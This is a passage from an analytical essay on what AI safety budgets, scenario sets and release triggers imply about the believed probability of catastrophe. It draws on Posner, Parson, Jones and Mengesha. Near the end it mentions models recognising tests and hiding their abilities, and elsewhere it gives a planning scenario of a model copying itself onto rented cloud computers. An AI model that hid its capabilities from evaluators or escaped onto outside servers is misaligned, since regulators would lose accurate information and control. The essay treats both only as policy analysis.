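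The same $4 million looks about right for a ten-kilometre asteroid, which would kill everyone. Posner put that loss at only $600 trillion, because he cut the value of a life to $50,000 for dangers with a yearly probability below one in a million. The budget then implies a probability on the order of 1 in 100 million, close to the estimated rate of one strike every 50 to 100 million years. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for this cut persuasive. Valuing each life at $2 million would make the implied probability about 1 in 6 billion. The $4 million also bought protection against asteroids of every size, so comparing all of it with the loss from each size counts the same money more than once.

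Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on a talk Posner gave about the book, has a much smaller gap. It puts the estimated chance of the strike that kills 1.5 billion people at 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million. Parson gives that range for the ten-kilometre asteroid, so the two strikes were probably confused in either the talk or the article.

The article also makes a good objection about which spending to count. Posner valued the loss from a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion and counted $2 billion a year of federal research against it, which implies a probability of 1 in 500,000. Adding intelligence work, military operations against terrorists and much of biotechnology would, by the article's guess, raise the implied probability to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. That range requires between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year of relevant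 spending. Neither the narrow count nor the broad one is obviously correct, since most of the extra money would have gone to intelligence and medicine even without any fear of a plague.

Posner's climate estimate shows how easily an implied probability can change. He set $1.7 billion of yearly spending against a $67 trillion loss from abrupt warming and reported an implied probability of 1 in 388,000. Parson corrected an arithmetic error, which changed the figure to 1 in 39,000. He then added about $3 billion of climate technology spending that Posner had left out and moved the loss a few decades into the future. The result was about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is within the range suggested by expert surveys, so the apparent underspending largely disappeared.

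The spending and the expected losses must also cover the same period. Posner (2006) makes this point about tsunamis in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, where a year's spending on protection should be compared with a year's expected losses, not the total.

### Parson's correction

Posner's ratio compares total spending with total loss, the same mistake as dividing the whole $20 million by everything it averts. Parson traces the method to the Hand rule, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 negligence case. Under that rule, someone who fails to take a precaution is liable if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss. But finding the best level of spending requires knowing how much the last dollar lowers that probability.

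Parson works this out for a probability P that falls with spending E at a constant elasticity a:

P = k × E^(−a)

An elasticity of 0.5 means that 1 percent more spending lowers the probability by about 0.5 percent of its current level. The best budget makes the sum of spending and expected loss, E + P × L, as small as possible. At that point one more dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so a × P × L / E = 1. Rearranging gives:

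E/L = a × P

Posner's ratio therefore equals the probability only when the elasticity, a, is 1. If a is 0.01, the implied probability is 100 times Posner's figure. For the two-kilometre asteroid, that makes it about 1 in 7.5 million, which is still only one-thirtieth of the estimate. Posner's conclusion holds unless a is below about 0.0003. It could have been that low for telescopes alone, because finding an asteroid doesn't stop it, and Parson notes that nobody was then developing a way to deflect one.

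A low safety budget can be the best choice even when disaster is likely. The best budget is zero if no measure can reduce the risk, and small if a cheap measure would remove it entirely.

Parson's collider example is closer to AI policy. Before a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory started up in 2000, physicists assessed whether it could create a kind of matter that converts everything it touches, leaving the Earth as a dense sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely. Posner asserted that nobody was spending anything to prevent it, which would imply a probability of zero. Parson replies that the safety assessments should count, and that spending $1 million a year would imply a probability of 1 in 600 million. Neither figure is much evidence of what anyone believed. The only evident way to reduce the risk was to close the collider or restrict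 the research, and the resulting loss to science wouldn't appear in any safety budget.

The decision to run the collider is more informative than the safety spending. Posner at first valued its benefits at $250 million a year, which comes to $400 million over ten years after subtracting costs and discounting. If a disaster would mean a loss of $600 trillion, running the collider is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below about 1 in 13 million. But if the benefits are $200 million a year, the collider isn't worth building even with no risk.

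Many AI safety measures also cost far more than governments spend on them. A rule that delays a model's release by six months needs only a few officials to enforce it, while the developer loses revenue and customers wait. Inferring the government's view of the risk from its enforcement budget would therefore give far too low a figure.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of national income should go to preventing AI from killing everyone. In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of it AI either causes extinction or doesn't, and more spending makes extinction less likely. The best budget satisfies:

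s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, η is the elasticity of the risk with respect to spending, and δ is the risk. V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so V is about 180. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the formula gives spending of 1.8 percent of GDP. When s is small, this is Parson's formula with human lives as the loss.

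In the full model the elasticity changes with spending. With x as the share of income spent, the risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. In Jones's baseline, the initial risk is 1 percent, spending could remove half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best budget is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk.

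Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn values. The average best budget was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in 33.1 percent of the runs it was best to spend nothing. The simulations still depend on a judgment about likelihood, because Jones drew the risk evenly between 0 and 2 percent. When Jones raised the upper end to 10 percent, the average best budget rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

These budgets look too high for the stated risks. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years of GDP, and in the baseline it lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. After discounting, Jones values a remaining life at about 120 years of consumption. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is therefore worth about 0.4 years of consumption, a quarter of what it costs (consumption equals GDP in the model). The March 2025 version of the paper seems to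 compare spending over a whole decade with a life valued in single years of consumption, which understates the relative cost of safety by a factor of ten.

With ten years of spending counted in full, a risk of 1 percent would justify no spending under the baseline assumptions. The same equations give 8.3 percent of GDP for a risk of 5 percent and 15.8 percent for a risk of 10 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The case for very large budgets therefore still holds for people who expect a risk of 5 or 10 percent within about a decade.

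### Running the model in reverse

Solving Jones's short formula for δ gives the risk that a budget implies. If the United States spends $1 billion a year on preventing an AI catastrophe, out of a GDP of about $31 trillion, then an elasticity of 0.01 and a V of 180 imply a risk of about 1 in 56,000. This is best read as a yearly risk, because the formula compares a year's spending with a life valued in years of consumption. Over a decade, the risk comes to about 1 in 5,600, or 0.018 percent.

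In the full model, as Jones sets it up, spending nothing is best whenever the risk is below about 0.24 percent. (Jones's simplified condition gives about 0.33 percent because it approximates a logarithm.) Counting all ten years of spending raises the exact threshold to about 2.4 percent. A budget of $1 billion a year is so small next to GDP that the risk it implies is barely above the threshold. The same budget therefore implies a risk of 0.018 percent over the decade under one formula and about 2.4 percent under the full model, more than 100 times as high.

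Nearly all of the difference comes from how effective the first dollars are in each formula. With a constant elasticity, going from $1 to $2 lowers the risk by the same proportion as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, so the first dollars are enormously effective. Some spending is worthwhile however small the risk, and a tiny budget implies a tiny risk. In the full model, the first dollar has only a limited effect. If the risk is too low for that dollar to pay for itself, no later dollar will either. At $1 billion a year, the elasticity in the full model is about 0.0001, not 0.01.

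In the full model, budgets are also nearly useless for distinguishing one belief from another. Spending 1 percent of GDP, or about $310 billion a year, implies a risk of about 2.6 percent over the decade, hardly more than the 2.4 percent implied by $1 billion.

Jones has no measurements that would settle which formula is better at this scale. Early AI safety money may buy the cheapest and most useful precautions, which would favour a formula that starts steeply. But a testing office with three employees might achieve almost nothing.

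Even with the short formula, a small budget can reflect either a belief that the risk is low or doubt that spending would reduce it. An official who puts the risk at 5 percent over the decade can consistently defend spending only $1 billion a year by assuming an elasticity of about 0.00004, which means that doubling the budget would lower the risk by only about 0.0025 percent of its current level. The budget also doesn't reveal the official's timeline, because δ combines the chance that AI arrives with the chance that it then does harm.

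### Actual budgets

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the main US government body for testing advanced AI. According to FedScoop, it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, lists its current funding as $11 million and the fiscal 2027 request as $28 million.

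Philanthropists spend much more. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists figures for individual funders that total about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, a few grants may appear twice, and not all of the money is American. The table applies Jones's short formula to each amount, with an elasticity of 0.01, a V of 180 and US GDP of $31 trillion.

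| Annual spending | Amount | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 1 in 5.6 million |
| CAISI, request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Philanthropy, 2025 | $550 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Illustrative US budget | $1 billion | 1 in 56,000 |
| Philanthropy, expected in 2026 | $1.8 billion | 1 in 31,000 |

None of these amounts is the total that the formula requires. CAISI might reasonably stay small if others were already doing the most useful work.

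AI companies also budget for safety research, and much of that budget is computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for one week. It would be hard to infer a probability of catastrophe from that 6 percent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among safety research, research on more capable AI, and customers. A regulator limits how much service customers can lose. Within that limit, a plan that takes computing power from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. In both cases, the result is within one percentage point of the best plan Gan tested that also slows capability research. A regulator who puts the risk at 75 percent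 and one who puts it at 25 percent could therefore choose the same division.

### Break-even analysis in US regulation

US agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, according to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*. Their guidance is Circular A-4, from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Under the 2003 version, an agency that can't put a figure on an important benefit should ask how small the benefit could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. The Biden administration replaced that version in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the budget office reinstated it in February 2025.

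Break-even figures for AI depend on which version of the circular an agency uses, because much of the harm would come years after the spending. The 2003 version has agencies discount future benefits at 3 and 7 percent a year, while the 2023 version used 2 percent.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the 7 percent rate for a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost up to $400 billion over a decade. They estimate that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over that decade. At $7 million per life, that reduction is worth $646 billion to the United States.

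The package therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or about 0.04 at a 2 percent discount rate. A sceptic who accepts the cost and the value of a life has to decide whether the package has at least a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That is still a judgment about likelihood, but it concerns how much the measures would achieve and doesn't require an exact figure for the risk. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the cost, and that part alone would break even if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

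In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart used break-even analysis to criticise American spending on homeland security. Annual spending had risen by about $75 billion since the attacks of September 11, 2001. To justify that increase, the extra security would have had to stop 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the one attempted in Times Square in 2010, or more than four a day. Readers can reject that number without first agreeing on the probability of terrorism. The number depends on the size of the attack, however, and preventing far fewer attacks like those of 2001 would justify the same spending.

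### When something else sets the budget

A measure can have benefits that don't depend on the catastrophe. If these are worth B, the break-even probability falls from C/L to (C − B)/L, and if B is at least as large as C, the budget implies nothing about the risk. For example, NIST justifies the proposed increase in CAISI's budget to $28 million as a way to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure the country's dominance in the market, so an official who thought AI catastrophe impossible could support the increase.

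Shulman and Thornley use such benefits deliberately. They estimate that the pandemic measures in their package would cost less than $32 billion a year. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so the measures would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the spending can be justified without estimating the chance of one that kills billions. For AI, the closest equivalent benefit would be protection against fraud and ordinary cyberattacks.

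Because of politics, a budget may not reflect the beliefs of the people who wrote it. The bill to put CAISI into law would give it $20 million a year, but FedScoop quotes the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, as saying CAISI really needs closer to $100 million. Under Jones's short formula, the second figure implies five times the risk of the first, although Obernolte's opinion of the risk is presumably the same in both cases. CAISI's budget also stayed at $10 million for three years while many forecasters moved their predicted dates for advanced AI much closer.

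Philanthropic budgets for AI safety depend on how much money donors have, so their total could more than triple without anyone becoming more worried about AI risk. Of the increase expected in 2026, $250 million comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and made no AI safety grants in 2025.

A country may also spend little because most of the benefit would go to others. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion measure that would lower the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By their conservative figures, it would be too expensive for the United States to fund alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. A government that refused to pay for it alone might still agree with its allies about the risk.

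In a summary of research on catastrophe policy, the American Economic Association notes that cost-benefit analyses usually treat each danger separately, although governments should consider them all at once. A country that pays for defences against several catastrophes has less left to consume, so it loses more by giving up each further dollar. It might reject an AI measure that it would have bought if AI were the only danger.

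When capacity limits spending, a budget implies only a lower bound on the government's estimate of the risk. If an agency can hire just 50 qualified testers, a government that pays for all 50 and decides by expected value must think the risk is high enough to justify the last one. It might think the risk is far higher but have nobody else to hire.

A vote on a specific proposal is easier to interpret than a total budget. Congress has not settled CAISI's budget for fiscal 2027, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that the current stopgap funding runs out on December 11. Suppose Congress grants the $28 million and then votes on the other $72 million that CAISI would need to reach Obernolte's figure, and everyone agrees that the extra money would prevent a tenth of the expected harm from a $1 trillion disaster.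 The extra money would break even if the disaster had a yearly probability of 0.072 percent. A legislator who believes that CAISI could find the staff and that the money has no better use, but still votes no, is acting as though the disaster were less likely than that.

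## How does the choice of scenarios weight the future?

Officials who don't want to estimate the probability of a disaster often test their plans against scenarios, or descriptions of possible futures, usually without saying how likely each one is. But someone has to choose which futures to describe, how many versions of each to include and how to combine the results. Any of these choices can influence the conclusion just as assigning probabilities would.

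### Dropping a future, or counting it twice

In the earlier choice between heavy action, moderate action and waiting, moderate action has the lowest average loss, at $30 billion, when officials give early, middling and late arrival equal weight. Heavy action is next, at $31.7 billion. If officials drop the late future because it makes for a dull planning exercise, heavy action has the lowest average loss, at $35 billion, compared with $40 billion for moderate action and $70 billion for waiting. If they drop the middling future instead, heavy action still has the lowest, at $32.5 billion, compared with $35 billion for moderate action. The result changes because dropping a future shifts its weight to the others. In both cases, the weight on early arrival rises from a third to a half, although officials have learned nothing new about it.

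Splitting a future into several stories increases its weight. Suppose the planning team writes two stories about early arrival, one in which an American company gets there first and one in which a Chinese company does, and each policy loses the same amount in both. Over the four stories, the average loss is 33.75 for heavy action, 37.5 for moderate action and 60 for waiting. Heavy action now does best because two of the four stories are about early arrival, which is equivalent to giving it a 50 percent chance. A team that preferred writing about slow progress could instead write seven stories about late arrival and one about each of the other futures. Waiting would then do best, with an average loss of 15.6 against 16.7 for moderate action.

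Officials who look only at each policy's worst loss can ignore duplicate futures, since repeating a future doesn't change the largest loss in a policy's row. But omitting a future can change their choice. Without the early future, the worst loss is 30 for heavy action, 20 for moderate action and 40 for waiting, so they would switch from heavy to moderate action.

Real scenario sets can contain many near-duplicates, though exact duplicates are rare. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) give the example of the 15 National Planning Scenarios, which US officials used in the 2000s to work out what the country needed to be able to do in an emergency. Twelve of them were about terrorism, and the resulting list leaned towards abilities for dealing with it. Valuing each ability by the number of scenarios in which it was useful would give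 terrorism 80 percent of the weight.

A future can also be missing because nobody thought of it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts can't assign a probability to the last group, so they end up planning as if such events were impossible, even though they don't believe that. Planners can also overlook one form of a familiar danger. Mengesha and colleagues recount that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the planners did not anticipate a disease that spreads from people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did.

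Carpenter and colleagues want teams of writers to keep producing detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each one is. American insurers already estimate losses this way for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them how much they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, but not how likely such an attack was. The proposal would leave out fewer possible futures, but a policy that adopted it could no longer claim to need no probabilities.

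### Equal steps along a scale

In robust decision making, a computer usually generates the futures, often thousands of them, by drawing a value for each uncertain quantity from a range. Spacing the draws evenly is not necessarily impartial, because a continuous quantity such as an arrival date has no natural divisions, so analysts must choose how to divide it.

Suppose analysts agree that transformative AI will arrive between 2 and 32 years from now, and they call arrival within 8 years early. If they space their scenarios evenly in years, 20 percent of the scenarios have early arrival, because 6 of the 30 years in the range are early. They could instead space the scenarios evenly in the logarithm of years, so that each doubling of the wait gets the same number of scenarios. That is a natural choice for someone who thinks the difference between 2 and 4 years matters as much as the difference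 between 16 and 32. Two of the four doublings in the range are early (2 to 4 years and 4 to 8), so 50 percent of the scenarios would then have early arrival.

Another analyst might treat the speed of progress as the uncertain quantity and spread probability evenly over it. If AI has a fixed distance to cover, the wait is inversely proportional to the speed, so a 2-year wait means progress 16 times as fast as a 32-year wait. On a scale where the slowest speed is 1 and the fastest is 16, any speed above 4 brings AI within 8 years. Those speeds cover 12 of the 15 units in the range, so early arrival gets a probability of 80 percent.

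| How the analysts space the futures | Early | Middling | Late | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps in years, from 2 to 32 | 20% | 27% | 53% | Moderate |
| Equal steps in the logarithm of years, from 2 to 32 | 50% | 25% | 25% | Heavy |
| Equal steps in speed, from 2 to 32 years | 80% | 13% | 7% | Heavy |
| Equal steps in years, from 2 to 62 | 10% | 13% | 77% | Waiting |

The last row keeps equal steps in years but extends the range to 62, perhaps to be fair to people with long timelines. All 30 extra years count as late, so early arrival's share halves and waiting becomes the best choice. The analyst behind each row could truthfully describe the scenarios as evenly spaced.

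Analysts make a further judgment when they draw several quantities independently. Suppose a tenth of the futures have very low investment in AI and a tenth have very slow growth in computing power. If the computer draws the two independently, only 1 percent of the futures have both. But investment pays for computing power, so the two would tend to occur together, and the true share might be close to 10 percent. A plan that fails only when both happen would then seem as much as ten times safer than it is.

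### One scenario with a veto

When officials judge policies by their worst loss, a single scenario can settle the choice. Suppose a member of the planning team adds a fourth future to the original three, where AI arrives early but safety rules have kept AI security tools away from hospitals and banks, leaving them with no defence against AI-assisted attacks. Heavy action loses 120, moderate action 110 and waiting 105. Officials who minimise the worst loss would switch from heavy action to waiting. An official who used expected value and thought the original three futures equally likely would wait only if they gave the new one a probability above 77 percent.

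Critics of the plan will then argue about whether the fourth scenario is plausible enough to include, which is a dispute about likelihood that allows only a yes or no answer.

In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) sort 11 common decision rules by the scenarios each one uses. Maximin and minimax regret each use a single scenario to score an option, and the equal-weights rule uses all of them.

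McPhail and colleagues then compared the rules on real and hypothetical planning problems. One was the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, with 72 plans and 125 climate change scenarios. Maximin and the equal-weights rule put only 41 percent of the pairs of plans in the same order, when two random rankings would be expected to agree on 50 percent. But the two rules agreed on 90 to 100 percent of pairs in two other problems. One was Lake Como in Italy, with 19 ways of operating the lake and 28 scenarios, and the other was a hypothetical Dutch river, with 11 flood plans and 3,000 scenarios.

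Rules tend to agree when the same options do well in most scenarios. AI policy may be more like the Adelaide case. In the loss table, the three policies rank in opposite orders depending on whether AI comes early or late. The figures are invented, but real policies will follow the same pattern when preparation is costly and helps mainly if AI comes soon.

### Is neutral sampling neutral?

Water planners call an analysis "scenario neutral" if they test policies across many futures without judging how likely each one is. Reed (2020) describes in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* how analysts start by treating the futures as equally likely, then judge their relevance and likelihood later with the people affected.

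Quinn, Hadjimichael and colleagues (2020), in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, tested this practice in the Colorado River Basin. Hundreds of users there hold rights to the river's limited water, and older rights generally take priority over newer ones. The researchers ran the same kind of analysis with four sets of scenarios:

- a neutral sample centred on recent history
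- scenarios based on climate projections
- scenarios based on reconstructions of the distant past
- a neutral sample wide enough to span the other three

The ranking of users by how well they could withstand shortages changed with the set of scenarios, as did the factors that most influenced those shortages. According to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, the differences could be stark. Planners use such results to decide which factors to monitor, so a poor choice of scenarios could lead them to monitor the wrong ones. Reed, who worked on the Colorado study, concludes that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems. The researchers advise using several competing sets, since nobody can know which is the most plausible.

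Analysts planning a reservoir system in Ethiopia ran into the same difficulty. They drew climate and economic conditions from a uniform distribution and a bell curve, then from wider versions of both. The wider versions produced lower robustness scores, and the choice of distribution could change which conditions seemed to threaten the most robust plan. The analysts recommend a wide uniform distribution. This is sensible for finding failures, because a wide range includes unusual conditions, but more doubtful for averaging losses, because it also gives those conditions more weight, as the 62-year range did.

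The main evidence on the other side comes from *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020). The researchers compared 4,611 strategies for controlling a town's pollution of a lake, a standard textbook problem, across 18,000 scenarios. Some sets of scenarios clustered around four distinct futures, others ran in a line from the best conditions to the worst, and the rest were spread evenly. Switching between these kinds of set often changed a strategy's robustness score by more than 10 percent, but the strategies mostly kept the same ranking. The researchers conclude that decision makers in this case would make similar choices whichever set they used.

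The result is reassuring about how scenarios are spaced, but not about what they omit or how wide a range they cover, because all three arrangements drew on the same ranges of conditions. McPhail and colleagues cite a study of airport planning in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but lost to it when they covered a wide range.

They also ranked the strategies on one measure at a time, such as the peak level of phosphorus in the lake. A strategy that releases less pollution will do better on that measure in almost any scenario, so its rank is unlikely to change. In the AI example, the order can reverse because the losses combine the harm with the cost of preventing it.

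The choice of scenarios can determine whether a plan meets a fixed standard, even when it doesn't change how the plans rank. If ministers will fund only plans that succeed in 80 percent of scenarios, a plan whose score falls from 85 to 76 percent loses its funding, even if it still ranks first.

### Official scenarios for AI

Governments and international bodies have mostly written small sets of AI scenarios by hand. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four courses that AI progress might take, from a stall to an acceleration. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says the scenarios draw on expert insights and its own trial indicators of AI capability, and calls all four plausible.

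If officials gave these four scenarios equal weight, they would be giving a stall by 2030 a one in four chance. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect rapid progress, would presumably give it a much lower chance. A stall can still be worth including to test a plan, because a government that spends heavily on preparing for fast progress should know what that spending would achieve if progress stopped.

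The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five scenarios: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It groups them by whether AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off, though they also differ in areas such as security, job losses and cooperation between countries. With five scenarios in three groups, at least one group contains only one scenario. That group gets 20 percent of the weight if a department weights the scenarios equally, and 33 percent if it weights the groups equally.

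The Government Office for Science describes the five scenarios as "plausible and stretching", which suggests that each should be demanding but likely enough to take seriously. Neither word sets a number. The 2025 version, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, says that scenarios "are not predictions", and Londonderry Chamber's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a summary for local businesses, reports that the office stresses the same about the new set. But the 2025 version also presents scenarios as a way to find a course of action that can withstand a range of future conditions. If a department requires a policy to withstand all five, failing in any one scenario is enough to rule the policy out, even though nobody has said how likely that scenario is.

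Both sets of scenarios stop at 2030, so they represent the view that transformative AI will arrive in 2045 only as slow progress up to 2030. A testing office that needs ten years to train its staff would look like a waste of money in every scenario, because none runs long enough for the office to become useful.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000. These limits are explicit, so officials can at least see and criticise them. The likelihood limit, for example, does not depend on how bad the event would be. A disaster that would kill all of the UK's roughly 70 million people could be left out for falling just below the limit, even though it would amount to nearly 700 expected deaths a year.

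### Capability-based planning

Defence planners have long used scenarios to decide what a government must be able to do, without first deciding which threat is most likely. Mengesha and colleagues applied this method, known as capability-based planning, to four dangers from AI: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each danger, they chose three two-way distinctions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations. They selected scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, and when several fitted the same combination, they kept the more severe.

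They then asked whether each government capability on a list, such as cutting off access to a dangerous model, would help in each scenario. A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes a predefined test. To pass the test they call "no-regret", a capability must be at least partly effective and do no severe harm of its own.

Each of the four dangers has eight combinations, so each makes up a quarter of the total. If the researchers had added a fourth distinction for loss of control, that danger would have had 16 of 40 combinations, or 40 percent. One of the distinctions they did use for loss of control is whether AI has begun to improve itself, so half of the combinations for that danger assume that it has. They acknowledge that, without weights, "library composition becomes the implicit weighting", and that adding explicit weights would bring back the prediction problem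 the method is supposed to avoid.

The library also leans toward dangers with a clear trigger or a tangible harm. The researchers chose these where possible because it is easier to say when such a crisis begins. That leaves little room for gradual harms, such as people slowly losing influence over an economy run by AI. The researchers also compared their scenarios with the five British futures. In a first rough coding, every scenario could happen in at least two of them, so the researchers argue that the UK government can't dismiss the resulting needs as outside its own range of uncertainty. But they acknowledge that most of their scenarios fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. A government that thought Slow Burn much more likely would have good reason to reorder the list.

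They have rated only 13 of 65 capabilities so far, with at most two ratings for each, and they treat the results as tentative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities that can change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions helped in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a model already in use ranked first with 32 percent.

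The researchers suggest that if most rules rank the policies in the same order, a government could act before it has agreed on likelihoods or on how much risk to accept. This seems right about risk, but it doesn't follow for likelihoods, because all the rules use the same library of scenarios. Their agreement can't show that the ranking would stay the same if the library had more gradual harms or fewer fast ones.

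### Finding weaknesses and paying to fix them

Defenders of scenarios can reply that planners shouldn't average them. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use AGI forecasts to build scenarios, then concentrate on those that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those nobody has prepared for. The aim is to find where a plan fails. They add that preparing for harder cases often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

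The defence that no forecast is needed holds when scenarios are used to find gaps in preparation. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let it shut the computers down. If no such law exists, officials should know that whether the chance of the event is 1 percent or 30 percent. Further scenarios may reveal other gaps, while a duplicate does no harm and an absurd one takes only a few hours.

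The defence fails once officials start ranking the gaps or paying to close them. A gap that appears in three similar scenarios will then rank above one that appears in a single scenario, even if the single scenario is more likely than the other three together. One way to check is to add a copy of a scenario and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the number of scenarios is acting as a set of weights. (Worst-case rules pass this test, but officials who use them still have to decide which scenarios are likely enough to admit.)

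Closing some gaps costs so little that it is worthwhile even if a crisis is very unlikely. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis in advance. If that took $100,000 of staff time and would save $1 billion in a crisis, it would break even at a probability of 1 in 10,000. A standing team that cost $50 million a year and saved the same amount would need a yearly probability of 5 percent, and officials who disagree about timelines may well disagree about whether the probability is that high. The researchers accept that their ratings can't divide up a budget and offer them only as an order of priority, but even that order depends on which scenarios are in the library.

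## What do limits and triggers assume about likelihood?

Officials who don't trust anyone's choice of scenarios can wait for evidence instead. They pick a trigger, such as a failed safety test, and act only once a model meets it, so nobody has to predict which model will be dangerous or when it will appear. But whether waiting makes sense depends on how likely the danger was before anyone ran the test and how fast AI improves in the meantime.

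### Acting only on a positive test

Suppose a regulator can block a model's release and has a test for dangerous abilities. The test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but also flags 10 percent of harmless ones. Releasing a dangerous model costs 50 times as much as blocking a harmless one, so call those costs 50 and 1, and count correct decisions as free. The probability that the model is dangerous, before anyone runs the test, is the prior, p. The regulator has three options, with these expected costs:

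Always release: 50p

Always block: 1 − p

Block only if the test is positive: 0.2 × 50p + 0.1(1 − p) = 10p + 0.1(1 − p)

In the last line, the first term is the loss from dangerous models that the test misses, and the second is the loss from false alarms.

Blocking only on a positive test beats always releasing when 10p + 0.1(1 − p) < 50p, which simplifies to p > 0.1/40.1, or about 0.25 percent. It beats always blocking when 10p + 0.1(1 − p) < 1 − p, which simplifies to p < 0.9/10.9, or about 8.3 percent. It is therefore the best of the three rules only for someone whose prior lies between about 0.25 and 8.3 percent.

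Outside that range, the test result shouldn't change the decision. With these costs, blocking is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent, by the same reasoning that gives a budget its break-even probability. Someone whose prior is 0.1 percent should release the model even after a positive result, which raises the probability to only 0.8 percent because most positives are false alarms. Someone whose prior is 20 percent should block the model even if it passes, because a negative result still leaves a 5.3 percent chance of danger.

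If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the range falls to between 0.025 and 0.9 percent. So a regulator who says a missed danger would be terrible, but still waits for a positive test, must think the danger is quite unlikely.

A test that misses more dangerous models also narrows the range of priors for which waiting for a positive result is best. Models may recognise a test and hide what they can do, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. If hiding cut the share of dangerous models caught from 80 to 40 percent, the range would be 0.5 to 2.9 percent.

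When a test gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the regulator also has to choose a cutoff, and that choice points to one particular prior. The best cutoff is the score at which the expected cost of a miss just equals the expected cost of a false alarm. With costs of 50 and 1, suppose the regulator puts it at a score that dangerous models get twice as often as harmless ones. The implied prior is then about 1 percent. If the regulator waits for a score that dangerous models get 20 times as often, it is about 0.1 percent. (This assumes that higher scores always point more strongly to danger.)

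False alarms may also do more than delay one model. Mengesha points out that they damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, which makes later misses more likely.

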